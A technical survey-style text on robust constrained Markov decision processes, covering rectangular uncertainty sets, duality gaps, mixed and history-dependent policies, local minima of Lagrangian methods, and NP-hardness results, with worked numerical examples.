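Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular, and it is r-rectangular if r can be as large as the number of state-action pairs. Neither s-rectangularity nor r-rectangularity implies the other.

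The inspection machine's interval is (s,a)-rectangular because p affects only one action in one state. Most physical parameters affect more than one state or action. A robot's mass, for example, affects its movement everywhere, so a set that allows a different mass in each state contains models that could never occur. The guarantee still holds if the set contains the true model, but the worst case may be much too pessimistic. In the two-mode device, a single θ applies in both modes. If θ could differ between modes, the worst case would be θ = 0 in A and θ = 1 in B. The device would then change mode at every step and incur a cost of 10, about twice the true worst case of 5.01.

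The device's set is r-rectangular with r = 1. Grand-Clément shows that r-rectangular sets are as tractable as (s,a)-rectangular ones when rewards and costs depend only on the current state and action. But the device's cost also depends on the next mode, and when such dependence is allowed, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with r = 1.

### The robust Bellman equation

With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the worst-case cost of a stationary policy satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, the step-by-step recursion that solves ordinary MDPs. Let V(s) be the worst-case expected discounted cost starting from state s. Then

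V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) [ c(s, a) + γ max over p in U(s, a) of Σ_s' p(s') V(s') ].

Evaluating the right-hand side once is called a backup. In the three-state example, if the action's immediate cost is 1 and γ = 0.9, an ordinary backup gives 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The robust backup with a total variation radius of 0.1 gives 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum moves outside the sum over actions, because the set constrains the transition distributions for all the actions in a state jointly.

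To solve the equation, a program starts from any guess for V and repeatedly applies the backup to every state. This works because the backup is a contraction, which means it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses V and W differ by at most d in every state. For any fixed p, the averages Σ p(s')V(s') and Σ p(s')W(s') differ by at most d, so their maxima over p do too. The discount then reduces the difference to at most γd. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and all guesses lead to the same solution. At γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the error a hundredfold. An ordinary MDP needs the same number of rounds, but each round takes longer here because it includes the search for the worst p.

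Grand-Clément explains the result by treating nature as a decision-maker with its own MDP. The states are the same, nature's actions are the distributions it may choose, and its reward is the cost it inflicts. Rectangularity means that nature can choose its action freely in each state, as in an ordinary MDP. His argument also shows that a single model in U is the worst from every starting state. Engineers who have solved for V can therefore test any distribution ρ of starting states by computing Σ ρ(s)V(s), without searching for the worst model again.

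For the inspection machine, the constraint is a lower limit on visits, so the maximum becomes a minimum. A visit now counts for more than a chance of one later, so the worst case is always the probability that keeps the machine out of s1, p = 0.75. With x = 0.421, the equation gives 0.1 worst-case visits starting from s0 and 1.05 starting from s1.

### Models that change during a run

The RCMDP as stated assumes that the model stays fixed, but in practice it can change as machines wear out and people react to what they do. For rectangular sets, protecting against a model that changes from step to step does not require a stricter constraint. When the policy is stationary, choosing the model at each step to maximize the cost is an ordinary MDP with no cost limit, and such an MDP always has an optimal solution that makes the same choice at every visit to a state. That solution is a fixed model,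 so a changing model cannot raise the cost above that of the worst fixed one.

The robust inspection policy is therefore safe even if p drifts during a run, provided it stays between 0.25 and 0.75. With an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature can choose the next-state distribution after observing the current state and action. This covers other drivers who respond to an automated car, as long as their responses stay within the set.

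Non-rectangular sets do not protect against a model that changes over time. The two-mode device costs at most 5.01 under any fixed θ. If θ alternates between 0 and 1, the device changes mode at every step and costs 10, even though both values are in the allowed interval. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the model can change at every step in response to the current state and action, the worst case over any set equals the worst case over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. If the model can respond only to the state, the same holds for the smallest s-rectangular set. A rectangular set therefore suits a system that keeps changing, but is overcautious for a system with a single fixed but unknown parameter.

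### Setting the radius from data

If the data come from the real system, statistical methods can be used to choose the radius so that the uncertainty set is a confidence region, a set built from data that contains P* with a chosen probability such as 95 per cent. The RCMDP guarantee holds whenever P* is in the set, so it holds with at least that probability.

Russel and colleagues use a standard formula. Let n be the number of times the data contain a given state and action, and let δ be the acceptable chance that the set misses P*. They centre the set on the estimated probabilities and include every distribution for which the absolute differences add up to at most

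ψ = √( (2/n) log(|S| |A| 2^|S| / δ) ).

The total variation radius is half of ψ. The bound includes the factor |S||A| because it has to hold for every state and action at once, and the factor 2^|S| because it has to hold for every group of next states. With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the total variation radius is 0.26 after 100 observations of a state and action, and 0.026 after 10,000. The radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data.

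Actions that are rare in the data get very large uncertainty sets. In the same example, six or fewer observations give a radius above 1, so the set includes every possible distribution and nature can choose any of them. Large state spaces require far more data. With 1,000 states, a radius of 0.05 requires about 140,000 observations of each state-action pair, compared with about 2,700 for 10 states. Tighter bounds are possible if only a few states can follow each action and the designers know which ones.

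KL and chi-squared balls centred on an estimated model can exclude the true model, whatever their radius. Suppose an accident follows some action 1 per cent of the time. There is a 37 per cent chance that 100 observations of that action include no accident, in which case the estimated probability is zero and every KL or chi-squared ball around the estimate excludes the true model.

None of this helps with errors in a simulator. Suppose a simulator uses p = 0.5 when the real value is 0.75. A million simulated attempts would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.499 to 0.501, which is narrow but far from the real value. Wang and colleagues separate sampling error from model error in their analysis of KL sets. All their samples come from the nominal model, so more samples locate the centre of the ball more accurately, but the radius stays fixed.

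A radius meant to cover simulator error therefore has to come from another source, such as measurements of the real system, manufacturing tolerances or an engineer's judgement about what the simulator leaves out. Measurements give a proper confidence region, but only for the conditions in which they were taken. A tolerance or a judgement gives no probability that P* lies in U, unless someone can say how often similar judgements have been right.

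### Different worst models for reward and cost

The RCMDP takes the worst case for reward and the worst case for cost separately, so the two can come from different models. On the inspection machine, the reward is lowest when attempts usually succeed, at p = 0.25, and the visits are fewest when attempts usually fail, at p = 0.75. The worst-case reward falls as x rises, so the best robust policy uses the smallest x that meets the floor, x = 0.421.

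| Failure probability p | Reward at x = 0.421 | Visits at x = 0.421 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.727 | 0.273 |
| 0.50 | 1.810 | 0.190 |
| 0.75 | 1.900 | 0.100 |

The value of the robust problem is 1.727, which matches the closed-form solution that Ma and colleagues derive for this process. A reward of 1.727 and 0.1 visits can't occur together, because reward and visits always add up to 2. They are the worst cases under different models, and each is still a valid guarantee. Since the true model is unknown, the policy has to meet the floor on visits at p = 0.75, even though the reward is highest there.

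Russel and colleagues argue that because reward and cost come from the same run in reality, an algorithm can use one worst-case model for both, chosen according to which of the two has priority. On the inspection machine, this is safe only if the constraint has priority. If the engineers use p = 0.25 for both, x = 0.140 meets the floor in that model, but at p = 0.75 the same policy makes 0.034 visits, about a third of what the constraint requires. If they use p = 0.75 for both, they get the right policy but expect a reward of 1.9 when it could be as low as 1.727. With several cost limits, there may be no safe common model, since each cost can have its own worst case.

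Taking the worst cases of reward and cost separately also complicates the Lagrangian method, which merges the two using a multiplier. Wang and colleagues point out that the worst case of the merged reward is generally not the sum of the separate worst cases. With a multiplier of 1, the inspection machine's merged reward is 1 at every step, whether the machine is working or being inspected, so every policy scores 2 in every model. At x = 0.421, however, the separate worst cases add up to only 1.827.

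## The duality gap and the kinds of policy that close it

When p can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the best stationary policy for the inspection machine guarantees a reward of 1.727. The Lagrangian dual of the same problem has the value 1.755, so there is a duality gap. Ordinary CMDPs have no such gap, which is why many of their algorithms search for the right multiplier instead of handling the limit directly. Whether an RCMDP has a gap depends on which policies the problem allows, and papers that allow different policies have reached conclusions that seem to contradict each other.

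### Why an ordinary CMDP has no gap

In an ordinary CMDP, any weighted average of two policies' occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of a third stationary policy, because the flow equations are linear. Reward and cost are also linear in the occupancy measure, so the third policy's reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the other two policies' rewards and costs. The achievable pairs of reward and cost therefore form a convex set.

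On the same chart, a multiplier λ corresponds to a line of slope λ. Maximising the Lagrangian gives the lowest such line with no policy above it, and the maximum is the line's height at the cost limit b. The dual problem is to choose the slope that minimises this height. Because the region is convex, some line touches it at the constrained optimum, so the dual value equals the best reward. With finitely many states and actions, this equality is the duality theorem of linear programming, and it holds whenever some policy meets the limit.

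The duality gap can be zero even when the set of occupancy measures is not quite convex. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) studies problems that count the long-run average reward instead of the discounted total, where the occupancy measures of stationary policies can form a non-convex set. It proves that there is still no gap if some stationary policy keeps returning to every state, apart from states that all policies eventually leave for good. The set is then a polytope missing only some boundary points, and adding them back changes neither the constrained optimum nor the dual value.

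### A gap on the inspection machine

The averaging step fails when reward and cost have different worst models. Suppose we average the occupancy measures of the policies x = 0 and x = 1 for the inspection machine, with weights 0.55 and 0.45. The stationary policy with this average is x = 0.421 at p = 0.75, but x = 0.373 at p = 0.25. No single stationary policy matches both the average number of visits at p = 0.75 and the average reward at p = 0.25. Ma and colleagues credit Arnob Ghosh with pointing out in 2024 that the usual proof fails here, and they supplied the counterexample that confirms the gap.

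The worst-case reward occurs at p = 0.25 and the worst-case number of visits v at p = 0.75, so

worst-case reward = 16/(8 + 3x) and v = 2x/(8 + x).

Eliminating x gives

worst-case reward = (2 − v)/(1 + v) = 3/(1 + v) − 1.

This curve is convex, so it lies below the straight line between its endpoints. It runs from a reward of 2 with no visits at x = 0 to a reward of 16/11 with 2/9 of a visit at x = 1. At the floor of 0.1 visits, the reward is 1.9/1.1 = 19/11, or about 1.7273.

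For the dual, fix a multiplier λ and maximise (2 − v)/(1 + v) + λ(v − 0.1). This expression is convex in v, so its maximum is at one of the two ends:

- at x = 0 it equals 2 − 0.1λ;
- at x = 1 it equals 16/11 + (11/90)λ.

The first falls as λ grows and the second rises, so their maximum is smallest where they are equal, at λ = 27/11. The dual value is 2 − 2.7/11 = 193/110, or about 1.7545, and the gap is 193/110 − 190/110 = 3/110, or about 0.027.

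At λ = 27/11, only x = 0 and x = 1 maximise the Lagrangian. No multiplier makes x = 0.421 a maximiser, whereas in the ordinary problem the right multiplier left the best policy tied with the others. The dual value is still an upper bound, so no stationary policy can guarantee more than 1.7545. Ma and colleagues note that a gap does not by itself prevent a primal-dual algorithm from converging to the best policy, although local minima of the Lagrangian are another obstacle.

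The gap here is 1.6 per cent of the reward, but it can be larger. With γ = 0.99, p anywhere between 0 and 0.9, and a floor of 4 discounted visits, the best stationary policy guarantees 70.6 and the dual value is 77.9.

Ma and colleagues report a much larger duality gap for the original machine, 21/22, but this figure is not valid. They set the floor at 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9 of a visit, so the constrained problem has no solution and the dual falls without limit as λ grows. Their formula for the best policy would require x = 8, but x is a probability and cannot exceed 1. They get 0.5 for the constrained optimum and −0.45 for the dual, but the dual of a maximisation problem can never be lower than its optimum. Their theorem is still correct, because the same machine has a gap for every floor strictly between 0 and 2/9.

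A duality gap can also arise without model uncertainty. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with one known model and a limit of 0.4 on the expected peak cost, where the peak cost is the highest cost in a run. One action gives a reward of 4 at zero cost and ends the run. The other gives a reward of 8 at a cost of 0.5 and lets the run continue. To meet the limit, a stationary policy must stop with probability at least 0.2 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, its return is then at most 25.7, while the dual value is 64.8. Repeating a cost of 0.5 within a run doesn't raise the peak, so the expected peak cost is not a weighted sum over the occupancy measure.

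### Mixed policies

A mixed policy can reach the straight line above the curve. Suppose each inspection machine chooses x = 1 with probability 0.45 and x = 0 otherwise, then keeps that choice throughout. The worst-case expected visits are 0.45 × 2/9 = 0.1, which meets the floor. The worst-case expected reward is 0.45 × 16/11 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.7545, which equals the dual value, so the mixed policy closes the duality gap.

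The same reasoning works in general. Let α_i be the probability of drawing policy π_i, and suppose nature fixes the model without seeing the draw. The worst-case reward of the mixture is

min over P in U of Σ_i α_i J_r(π_i, P).

For each fixed P, the sum is linear in the weights, so its minimum over P is concave. The worst-case cost is a maximum of linear functions, so it is convex. Choosing the weights therefore means maximising a concave function subject to a convex constraint. A standard theorem shows that such problems have no duality gap if some policy keeps the worst-case cost strictly below the limit, which is Slater's condition.

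Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove strong duality under Slater's condition for a specific class of mixed policies. Each is a probability distribution over finitely many deterministic stationary policies, and the system draws one of them at the start of each episode. They define the worst-case value of a mixture as the average of its members' own worst cases,

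Σ_i α_i min over P in U of J_r(π_i, P).

This is linear in the weights. It never exceeds the earlier expression, because nature can now choose a different model for each member.

The two definitions agree for the inspection machine, where all the policies share the same worst models, but they can differ a great deal. Suppose a robot must take one of two corridors, exactly one of which is icy, and taking the icy one costs 1. Always going left and always going right each have a worst-case cost of 1, so the average of the worst cases is also 1. But a robot that tosses a coin has an expected cost of 0.5 whichever corridor is icy. Zhang and colleagues assume an (s,a)-rectangular set, which would have to allow ice in both corridors at once, so tossing a coin would not reduce the worst-case cost.

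With finitely many states and actions, their definition turns the choice of weights into a linear programme, so there is no gap as long as some mixture meets the limit. What Slater's condition adds in this case is a bound on the multiplier. Suppose a policy guarantees a reward R with slack ξ, and let D be the dual value. At the optimal multiplier λ*, the Lagrangian of this policy is at least R + λ*ξ and at most D, so

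λ* ≤ (D − R)/ξ.

For the inspection machine, the policy x = 1 has a slack of 11/90, and the bound on the multiplier is 27/11, which equals the optimal multiplier. If the floor rose to 2/9, no policy would have any slack. Every multiplier of 27/11 or more would then be optimal, and an algorithm could keep raising the multiplier indefinitely. Yu and colleagues likewise use Slater's condition only to bound the multiplier, and their strong-duality theorem does not require it.

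### One draw for a long deployment

If a factory runs thousands of machines, or restarts each one every morning with a newly drawn policy, its results will be close to the average over draws. But a machine that runs for ten years on one draw has a 55 per cent chance of never attempting an inspection. The expected number of visits over all draws still meets the floor, but the policy a machine draws determines whether that machine breaks it.

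A stationary policy also meets the limit only on average, but it treats all machines alike. With x = 0.421 and p = 0.75, 1.2 per cent of machines would still be uninspected after 40 steps.

Redrawing the policy during the run loses the advantage of mixing. Redrawing at every step amounts to the stationary policy x = 0.45, which guarantees a reward of only 1.711. Requiring every policy in the mixture to meet the floor doesn't help either, because none of them could then guarantee more than 1.727. The mixture's extra reward comes from the machines that are never inspected.

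A single draw is therefore reasonable when the limit applies to a shared total, such as the energy use of a fleet or the cost of many short episodes, but a poor choice when each patient, vehicle or machine must be safe individually.

### What memory can add

If the inspection machine's controller can remember its past, it can attempt an inspection with probability 4/9 at each step until one succeeds, and then never try again. Until the first success, the chance of success at each step is s = (4/9)(1 − p), so the expected discounted number of visits is s/(1 + s). At p = 0.75 this is 0.1, so the policy meets the floor. At p = 0.25 it is 0.25, which leaves a reward of 1.75.

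| Policy for the inspection machine | Worst-case visits | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary, x = 0.421 | 0.1 | 1.727 |
| Attempt with probability 4/9 until one succeeds, then stop | 0.1 | 1.750 |
| Mixed: x = 1 with probability 0.45, otherwise x = 0 | 0.1 | 1.755 |
| With probability 0.5, attempt at every step until one succeeds, then stop; otherwise never attempt | 0.1 | 1.786 |

The second policy achieves most of the gain from mixing while eventually inspecting every machine exactly once. When attempts usually succeed, a stationary policy keeps making visits that the floor does not require. Stopping after the first success saves reward in that case, which is the model where reward is lowest. The last policy adds a single random draw at the start and exceeds 1.755, so the dual value computed earlier bounds only stationary policies and their mixtures.

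Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that memory can also help in episodic problems, which last a fixed number of steps. A Markov policy here can depend only on the current state and the step number. Their example can be illustrated by a robot that works a morning and an afternoon. In the morning, it gets either a paid job or a maintenance slot, each with nominal probability 0.5. In the afternoon, it can choose between the two. Each job earns 1, and the robot must average at least one maintenance slot per day, even in the worst model.

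Suppose the uncertainty set is a KL ball with a radius of about 0.13, so the probability of a morning job can range from 0.25 to 0.75. A robot that remembers its morning can choose the other activity in the afternoon, which gives it one job and one maintenance slot every day under every model in the set. A Markov policy can only choose maintenance in the afternoon with a fixed probability q. In the worst case for maintenance, the robot gets a morning maintenance slot with probability 0.25, so q must be at least 0.75. In the worst case for reward, it gets a morning job with probability 0.25, and the afternoon adds at most another 0.25. The best Markov policy therefore guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, half as much as the policy with memory.

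Mixing Markov policies would not improve on this, because worst-case reward and worst-case maintenance are both linear in q. The problem therefore has no duality gap over Markov policies, but the best Markov policy is still far from the best policy overall. The loss shrinks with the ball's radius ρ, roughly as √(2ρ) when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.01, the best Markov policy guarantees about 0.86.

### Which policies each result covers

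Memory gives no advantage when a problem has only a cost limit, as in an ordinary CMDP with a known model, or only a rectangular uncertainty set, as in a robust MDP with no cost limit. *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain* (2025) extends the robust MDP result to long-run average reward. It shows that stationary policies do as well as history-dependent ones, even when nature can respond to the history, provided the robust Bellman equation for that setting has a solution.

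| Problem | Policies considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CMDP with a known model | Stationary | No gap, and memory does not help |
| Robust MDP with no cost limit, rectangular set | Stationary and history-dependent | Memory does not help |
| RCMDP | Stationary | A gap is possible (Ma and colleagues) |
| RCMDP | One draw per episode from deterministic policies | No gap under Slater's condition (Zhang and colleagues) |
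| Episodic RCMDP | Markov and history-dependent | Memory can help (Ganguly and Ghosh) |

The results in the third and fourth rows are compatible because they concern different kinds of policy. Ma and colleagues allow a policy to randomise afresh at every step, but not to make one random draw and keep the result. Zhang and colleagues allow only the second kind of randomisation. In an ordinary CMDP, both kinds achieve the same rewards and costs, so researchers had little reason to distinguish them in older papers. Wang, Miao and Zou's 2022 primal-dual method assumes strong duality, which Ma and colleagues' counterexample shows can fail for stationary policies.

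"Strong duality" has two meanings. In work on robust MDPs without a cost limit, including Grand-Clément's lecture notes, it means that the value is the same whether the policy or nature chooses first. Such a theorem doesn't involve a cost multiplier, so it cannot show that a Lagrangian method will solve an RCMDP.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Remembering the whole history is impractical, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Ganguly and Ghosh keep a single number instead, the part of the budget that remains. In terms of costs, it starts at B_1 = b and changes by

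B_{h+1} = B_h − c(s_h, a_h).

The policy then depends on the step, the state and the remaining budget. Over an episode of H steps, the limit holds if the worst-case expected value of B_{H+1} is at least 0. In a discounted problem, the right-hand side of the budget update is also divided by γ at each step. For the robot, a maintenance slot has a cost of −1 and the limit is −1. The remaining budget is 0 after a morning of maintenance, so the robot can take a job, but it is still −1 after a morning job, so the robot then needs a maintenance slot.

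The new state also changes what nature can do. For a stationary policy and a rectangular set, a model that changes during the run does no more harm than the worst fixed model, but this is no longer true for policies with memory. Ganguly and Ghosh describe a policy that reaches the same state by two routes, with a different remaining budget each time. A random transition follows, with probability p between, say, 0.25 and 0.75. A higher p helps the policy meet its floor after one route and hurts it equally after the other, so under any fixed p the policy collects exactly the 0.5 it needs. If nature can choose p after seeing the route, the total falls to 0.375.

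Ganguly and Ghosh therefore assume that nature can respond to the history. Nature then chooses separately for each combination of state and remaining budget, which makes the enlarged uncertainty set rectangular, so step-by-step recursion works again. The assumption is cautious, but any limit that holds against such an adversary also holds in every fixed model in U.

Their guarantee compares rewards with those of policies that meet the constraint on every path nature can produce, so they do not find the best policy that meets it on average. Requiring the constraint to hold on every path is much stricter and can rule out good policies even when the model is known. In one of their examples, an action leads with equal probability to a state that yields 1 unit of reward and 1 of the required quantity, or to a state that yields nothing. The required average is 0.5, so the action is acceptable on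 average and earns 0.5 in expectation. A policy that must meet the constraint on every path has to avoid the action and earns 0.

The requirement is hardest to satisfy with total variation sets, because nature can then move the system to states from which the limit cannot be met. The method enforces a limit on the average and can earn more reward than the policies in the comparison. Ganguly and Ghosh leave open whether a similar number of samples would suffice to match the best policy under the average limit.

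## Local minima and computational hardness

Even without a duality gap, the Lagrangian method can fail on an RCMDP. For each multiplier it has to find the policy that maximises the Lagrangian, usually by gradient ascent on the action probabilities. This works in an ordinary CMDP, where the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier is the return of an ordinary MDP. Gradient ascent on such a return approaches the optimum, provided the process has some chance of starting in each state. In an RCMDP, gradient ascent can settle on a policy that is far from the best.

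### Gradients that cancel

For the inspection machine with p anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and a multiplier of 2.25, the Lagrangian is the worst-case reward plus 2.25 times the amount by which worst-case visits exceed the floor of 0.1.

| x | Worst-case reward | Worst-case visits | Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0 | 1.775 |
| 0.67 | 1.598 | 0.155 | 1.721 |
| 1 | 1.455 | 0.222 | 1.730 |

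At x = 0.67, a small increase in x loses as much in reward as it gains in visits, so the two gradients cancel. Above that point the gain is larger than the loss, so gradient ascent continues to x = 1 even though x = 0 scores higher.

On this machine the trap disappears at the optimal multiplier of 27/11, where x = 0 and x = 1 tie. Kitamura and colleagues proved in 2024 that it remains in other problems. Their algorithm minimises cost, so the point where it gets stuck is a local minimum. For every discount factor γ, they construct a four-state problem with two models and one cost limit. One policy in this problem is a local minimum of the Lagrangian, but its value is at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)) (1.69 at γ = 0.9) above the lowest possible. For a suitable cost limit, the multiplier in this Lagrangian is also optimal.

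Only two of the four states involve a real choice. Always taking action a2 is the local minimum, and always taking a1 is better. At γ = 0.9, switching to a1 for one visit to the first state saves 0.925 of objective cost in the worst model for the objective, but adds 1.075 of constraint cost in the worst model for the constraint. Switching for one visit to the second state saves nothing and adds 0.075. A small change therefore always looks bad. If the policy takes a1 in both states, however, the system alternates between them in the objective's worst model and makes the saving again and again. The objective cost falls from 9.75 to 7.44, while the constraint cost rises only from 9.13 to 9.75. (These figures set a parameter of the construction, δ, to γ/12. The published proof sets it to γ/4, which gives only a third of the stated loss.)

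### The epigraph form

The gradients cancel because the Lagrangian adds them together. Kitamura and colleagues' remedy was to replace the sum by a maximum. Let f(π) be a policy's worst-case objective cost, and h(π) the amount by which its worst-case constraint cost exceeds b. The epigraph form of the problem is

minimise y subject to min over π of max{ f(π) − y, h(π) } ≤ 0.

Here y is a target for the objective. The condition holds if some policy meets both the target and the cost limit, so the smallest y for which it holds is the optimal value of the RCMDP. With several cost limits, the maximum includes one violation for each.

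For the inspection machine, bisection searches for the largest reward R that some x can guarantee along with 0.1 visits. Rewards lie between 0 and 2, so it first tests R = 1, which is achievable. R = 1.5 is also achievable but R = 1.75 is not, so the largest achievable R lies between them. Ten tests narrow it to an interval 0.002 wide around 1.727. The policies found approach x = 0.421, which no multiplier selects uniquely.

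Each test has to minimise the larger of the two shortfalls, and the algorithm does this by descending the gradient of whichever is currently larger. On the inspection machine, the descent can't get stuck in a suboptimal local minimum, because raising x increases the shortfall in reward and reduces the shortfall in visits. Their maximum therefore has a single minimum, where the two are equal.

Kitamura and colleagues believed they had proved that the maximum has no bad local minima in any RCMDP where every state can be a starting state. They concluded that their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the optimum after a number of worst-case evaluations proportional to ε⁻⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving ε would take about 16 times as many evaluations. The algorithm would have been the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal stationary policy in an RCMDP.

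### The error in the proof

An erratum on the paper's first page now withdraws that guarantee because the claim about local minima is mistaken. The epigraph form is still equivalent to the original problem, and the bisection still works if another method can solve the inner minimisation.

When several combinations of model and cost tie for the worst, each has its own gradient, and any weighted average of these gradients is a subgradient. Descent can stall at a policy where some subgradient allows no direction of improvement. The claim known as subgradient dominance was that a policy's distance from the optimum is at most a constant times the smallest rate of improvement that any of its subgradients allows. If this held, descent could stall only at an optimum.

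The proof established this bound for the individual gradients, using the theory of ordinary MDPs. To extend it to averages, it assumed that

min over y in Y of max over x in X of xy = min over y in conv(Y) of max over x in X of xy,

where conv(Y) contains Y and all weighted averages of its members. The products become inner products when x and y are vectors. Kitamura and colleagues, in a 2026 paper by a largely different group of authors, refute this with Y = {−1, 1} and X = [−1, 1]. If y = 1 the best x is 1, and if y = −1 the best x is −1, so the left-hand side is 1. But conv(Y) includes y = 0, for which xy is 0 whatever x is, so the right-hand side is 0. The same happens when one model calls for more of an action and another for less. Either gradient alone would allow an improvement, but their average allows none.

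The original argument was that the minimising average must be an individual gradient because, at one particular x, it gives the same value as some individual gradient. In the example, that x is 0, so −1, 0 and 1 all give a product of 0.

Qiuhao Wang, Chin Pang Ho and Marek Petrik published a similar claim in 2023 for robust MDPs with no cost limit. The 2024 paper pointed out an error in their proof, which bounds a nonnegative quantity by a nonpositive one, and attempted to correct it.

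### A counterexample with two models

The claim itself is also false. The 2026 paper gives a counterexample with three states, two actions, two models and a single cost. It can be pictured as two rooms and a toll gate, where passing through the gate costs 1.

- In model 1, action a1 leads to the left room for free. Action a2 leads to the right room, through the toll gate if the system is in the left one.
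- Model 2 is the mirror image, so a1 leads to the right room for free and a2 leads to the left room, through the gate if the system is in the right one.

The system starts in each room with probability 0.45 and at the gate with probability 0.1, and γ = 0.9. A policy that always takes a1 incurs a cost of 1 only when it starts at the gate, so its expected cost is 0.1 in both models. A policy that always takes a2 also incurs a cost of 1 one step later if it starts in the wrong room, which adds 0.45 × 0.9 and brings its expected cost to 0.505.

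| Probability of a1 in both rooms | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.10 |

Mixing the actions raises the worst-case cost because the system keeps returning to the room where a2 incurs the toll. Even taking a1 with probability 0.01 in the left room alone raises it from 0.505 to 0.577. So if descent starts at "always a2" with a small enough step size η, no action probability ever moves more than 3η from its starting value. A step that adds a little of a1 in one room makes the other model the worst case, and the next step reverses the change.

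In *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Li (2025) found a bad local minimum in a three-stage problem with two models.

### The reduction from 3-SAT

In the toll-gate example, descent fails from one starting point, but if it starts by taking a1 with probability 0.6 in both rooms, small steps lead to the better policy. Choosing a different start does not solve the problem in general, because finding even a near-optimal stationary policy for a finite list of models can be NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues prove this for any error ε below γ³/(2(1 − γ)), if costs per step lie between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 this bound is about 3.6, while the maximum total discounted cost of any policy is 10. Evaluating a policy is easy for a finite list of models, so the difficulty lies entirely in searching for a good one.

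The proof translates a standard NP-hard problem, 3-SAT, into a robust MDP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. The robust MDP has one model for each clause, and a run goes as follows:

1. The model sends the system from the start to its clause.
2. The policy picks one of the clause's three variables, and the system moves to that variable's state.
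3. The policy answers "true" or "false". If the answer makes the clause hold, the run costs nothing. Otherwise it costs 1 at every later step.

A stationary policy can't condition on the clause it came from, so it chooses each variable's value with the same probabilities in every clause. If an assignment satisfies the formula, a policy that follows it has cost 0 in every model. If no assignment does, then for any policy, the assignment that gives each variable the policy's more likely value violates some clause. In that clause's model, whichever variable the policy picks, it chooses the wrong value with probability at least 0.5, so its expected cost is at least γ³/(2(1 − γ)). An algorithm with a smaller error than this could distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT.

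This construction needs as many models as there are clauses. Li shows that finding the exact optimum is NP-hard even with two models. The proof starts from the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each stage, the policy's choice adds the next number to the cost under one model or the other, and the worst-case cost equals half the total only if an equal split exists. An extra cost stops the policy from dividing a number between the models by randomising. The result does not rule out efficient approximation with two models.

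### How many cost limits the proof needs

The 3-SAT construction fails for rectangular sets because nature could choose separately at each variable which answer to penalise. For (s,a)-rectangular sets, Kitamura and colleagues encode the clauses in the costs instead of the models. Nature still chooses which clause the system visits, but every later transition is known. Each clause has its own cost function, which charges a basic rate of 1/(2 − γ) per step at the clause and its variables, rising to 1 at a variable if the policy's answer does not satisfy the clause. The basic rate is high enough that the worst case for each cost is a visit to its own clause.

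Every limit is b = γ/((2 − γ)(1 − γ)), the total cost of a run that incurs only the basic rate. A stationary policy can meet all the limits if and only if the formula is satisfiable. Deciding whether an RCMDP has any feasible stationary policy is therefore NP-hard, even with an (s,a)-rectangular set. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every policy exceeds some limit by at least γ²/(2(2 − γ)), or 0.37 at γ = 0.9. Minimising the largest of several worst-case costs to within any smaller error is therefore also NP-hard. The epigraph method has to solve this minimisation problem at every step of its bisection.

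Each clause needs its own cost limit, so a formula with 100 clauses becomes an RCMDP with 100 limits. The erratum states without qualification that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard under (s,a)-rectangularity, but the proof does not cover problems with a single limit, such as a robot with one limit on energy use.

With a single limit and an (s,a)-rectangular set, feasibility is easy to check for the usual sets. Engineers can ignore the reward, use robust dynamic programming to find the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, and compare that cost with b. If the sets are polytopes, *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) shows that the exact version of this question is in NP, so a proposed solution can be checked efficiently. This is because some deterministic policy attains the minimum, and a linear programme can evaluate it.

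To find the policy with the best reward under that one limit, the epigraph method must balance two worst-case costs, and the reduction does not settle whether two are enough to make the problem hard. The gradient-conflict theorem shows only that one method can fail with a single limit. Without rectangularity, one limit is enough for hardness, because deciding whether some policy in the first construction has a worst-case cost of 0 is a feasibility question with one limit.

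Both constructions would fail if the policy had memory. A policy that remembered its clause could always give an answer that satisfies it, and so would meet every limit whether or not the formula was satisfiable. Drawing a policy at random at the start of the run does not help in the same way. In the rectangular construction, no policy can bring any worst-case cost below b, so a mixture meets all the limits only if every policy in it does.

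### When descent reaches the optimum

Kitamura and colleagues also identify two conditions, either of which is enough for subgradient dominance to hold if every state can be a starting state.

The first condition is that every policy has only one worst transition model, although several cost functions may tie. This always holds when the transition model is known, so the epigraph method keeps its guarantee for ordinary CMDPs with any number of limits. It also holds if departures from the nominal model carry a strong enough penalty, since the penalized worst case is then unique, but the penalty changes the problem being solved. The condition is of little use for a finite list of models, because the problem then reduces to an ordinary MDP. Li proves that if the worst model on such a list is always unique, it must be the same one for every policy, since the worst model can change only through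 a tie.

The second condition allows ties between transition models, but one of the tied models must give the highest expected future cost for every action in every state. An action that improves the policy in that model then improves it in all the others. The condition holds for (s,a)-rectangular and r-rectangular sets when there is only one cost. It fails for the toll gate. When the policy always takes a2, the two models tie, but a2 has the higher future cost under model 1 in the left room and under model 2 in the right room.

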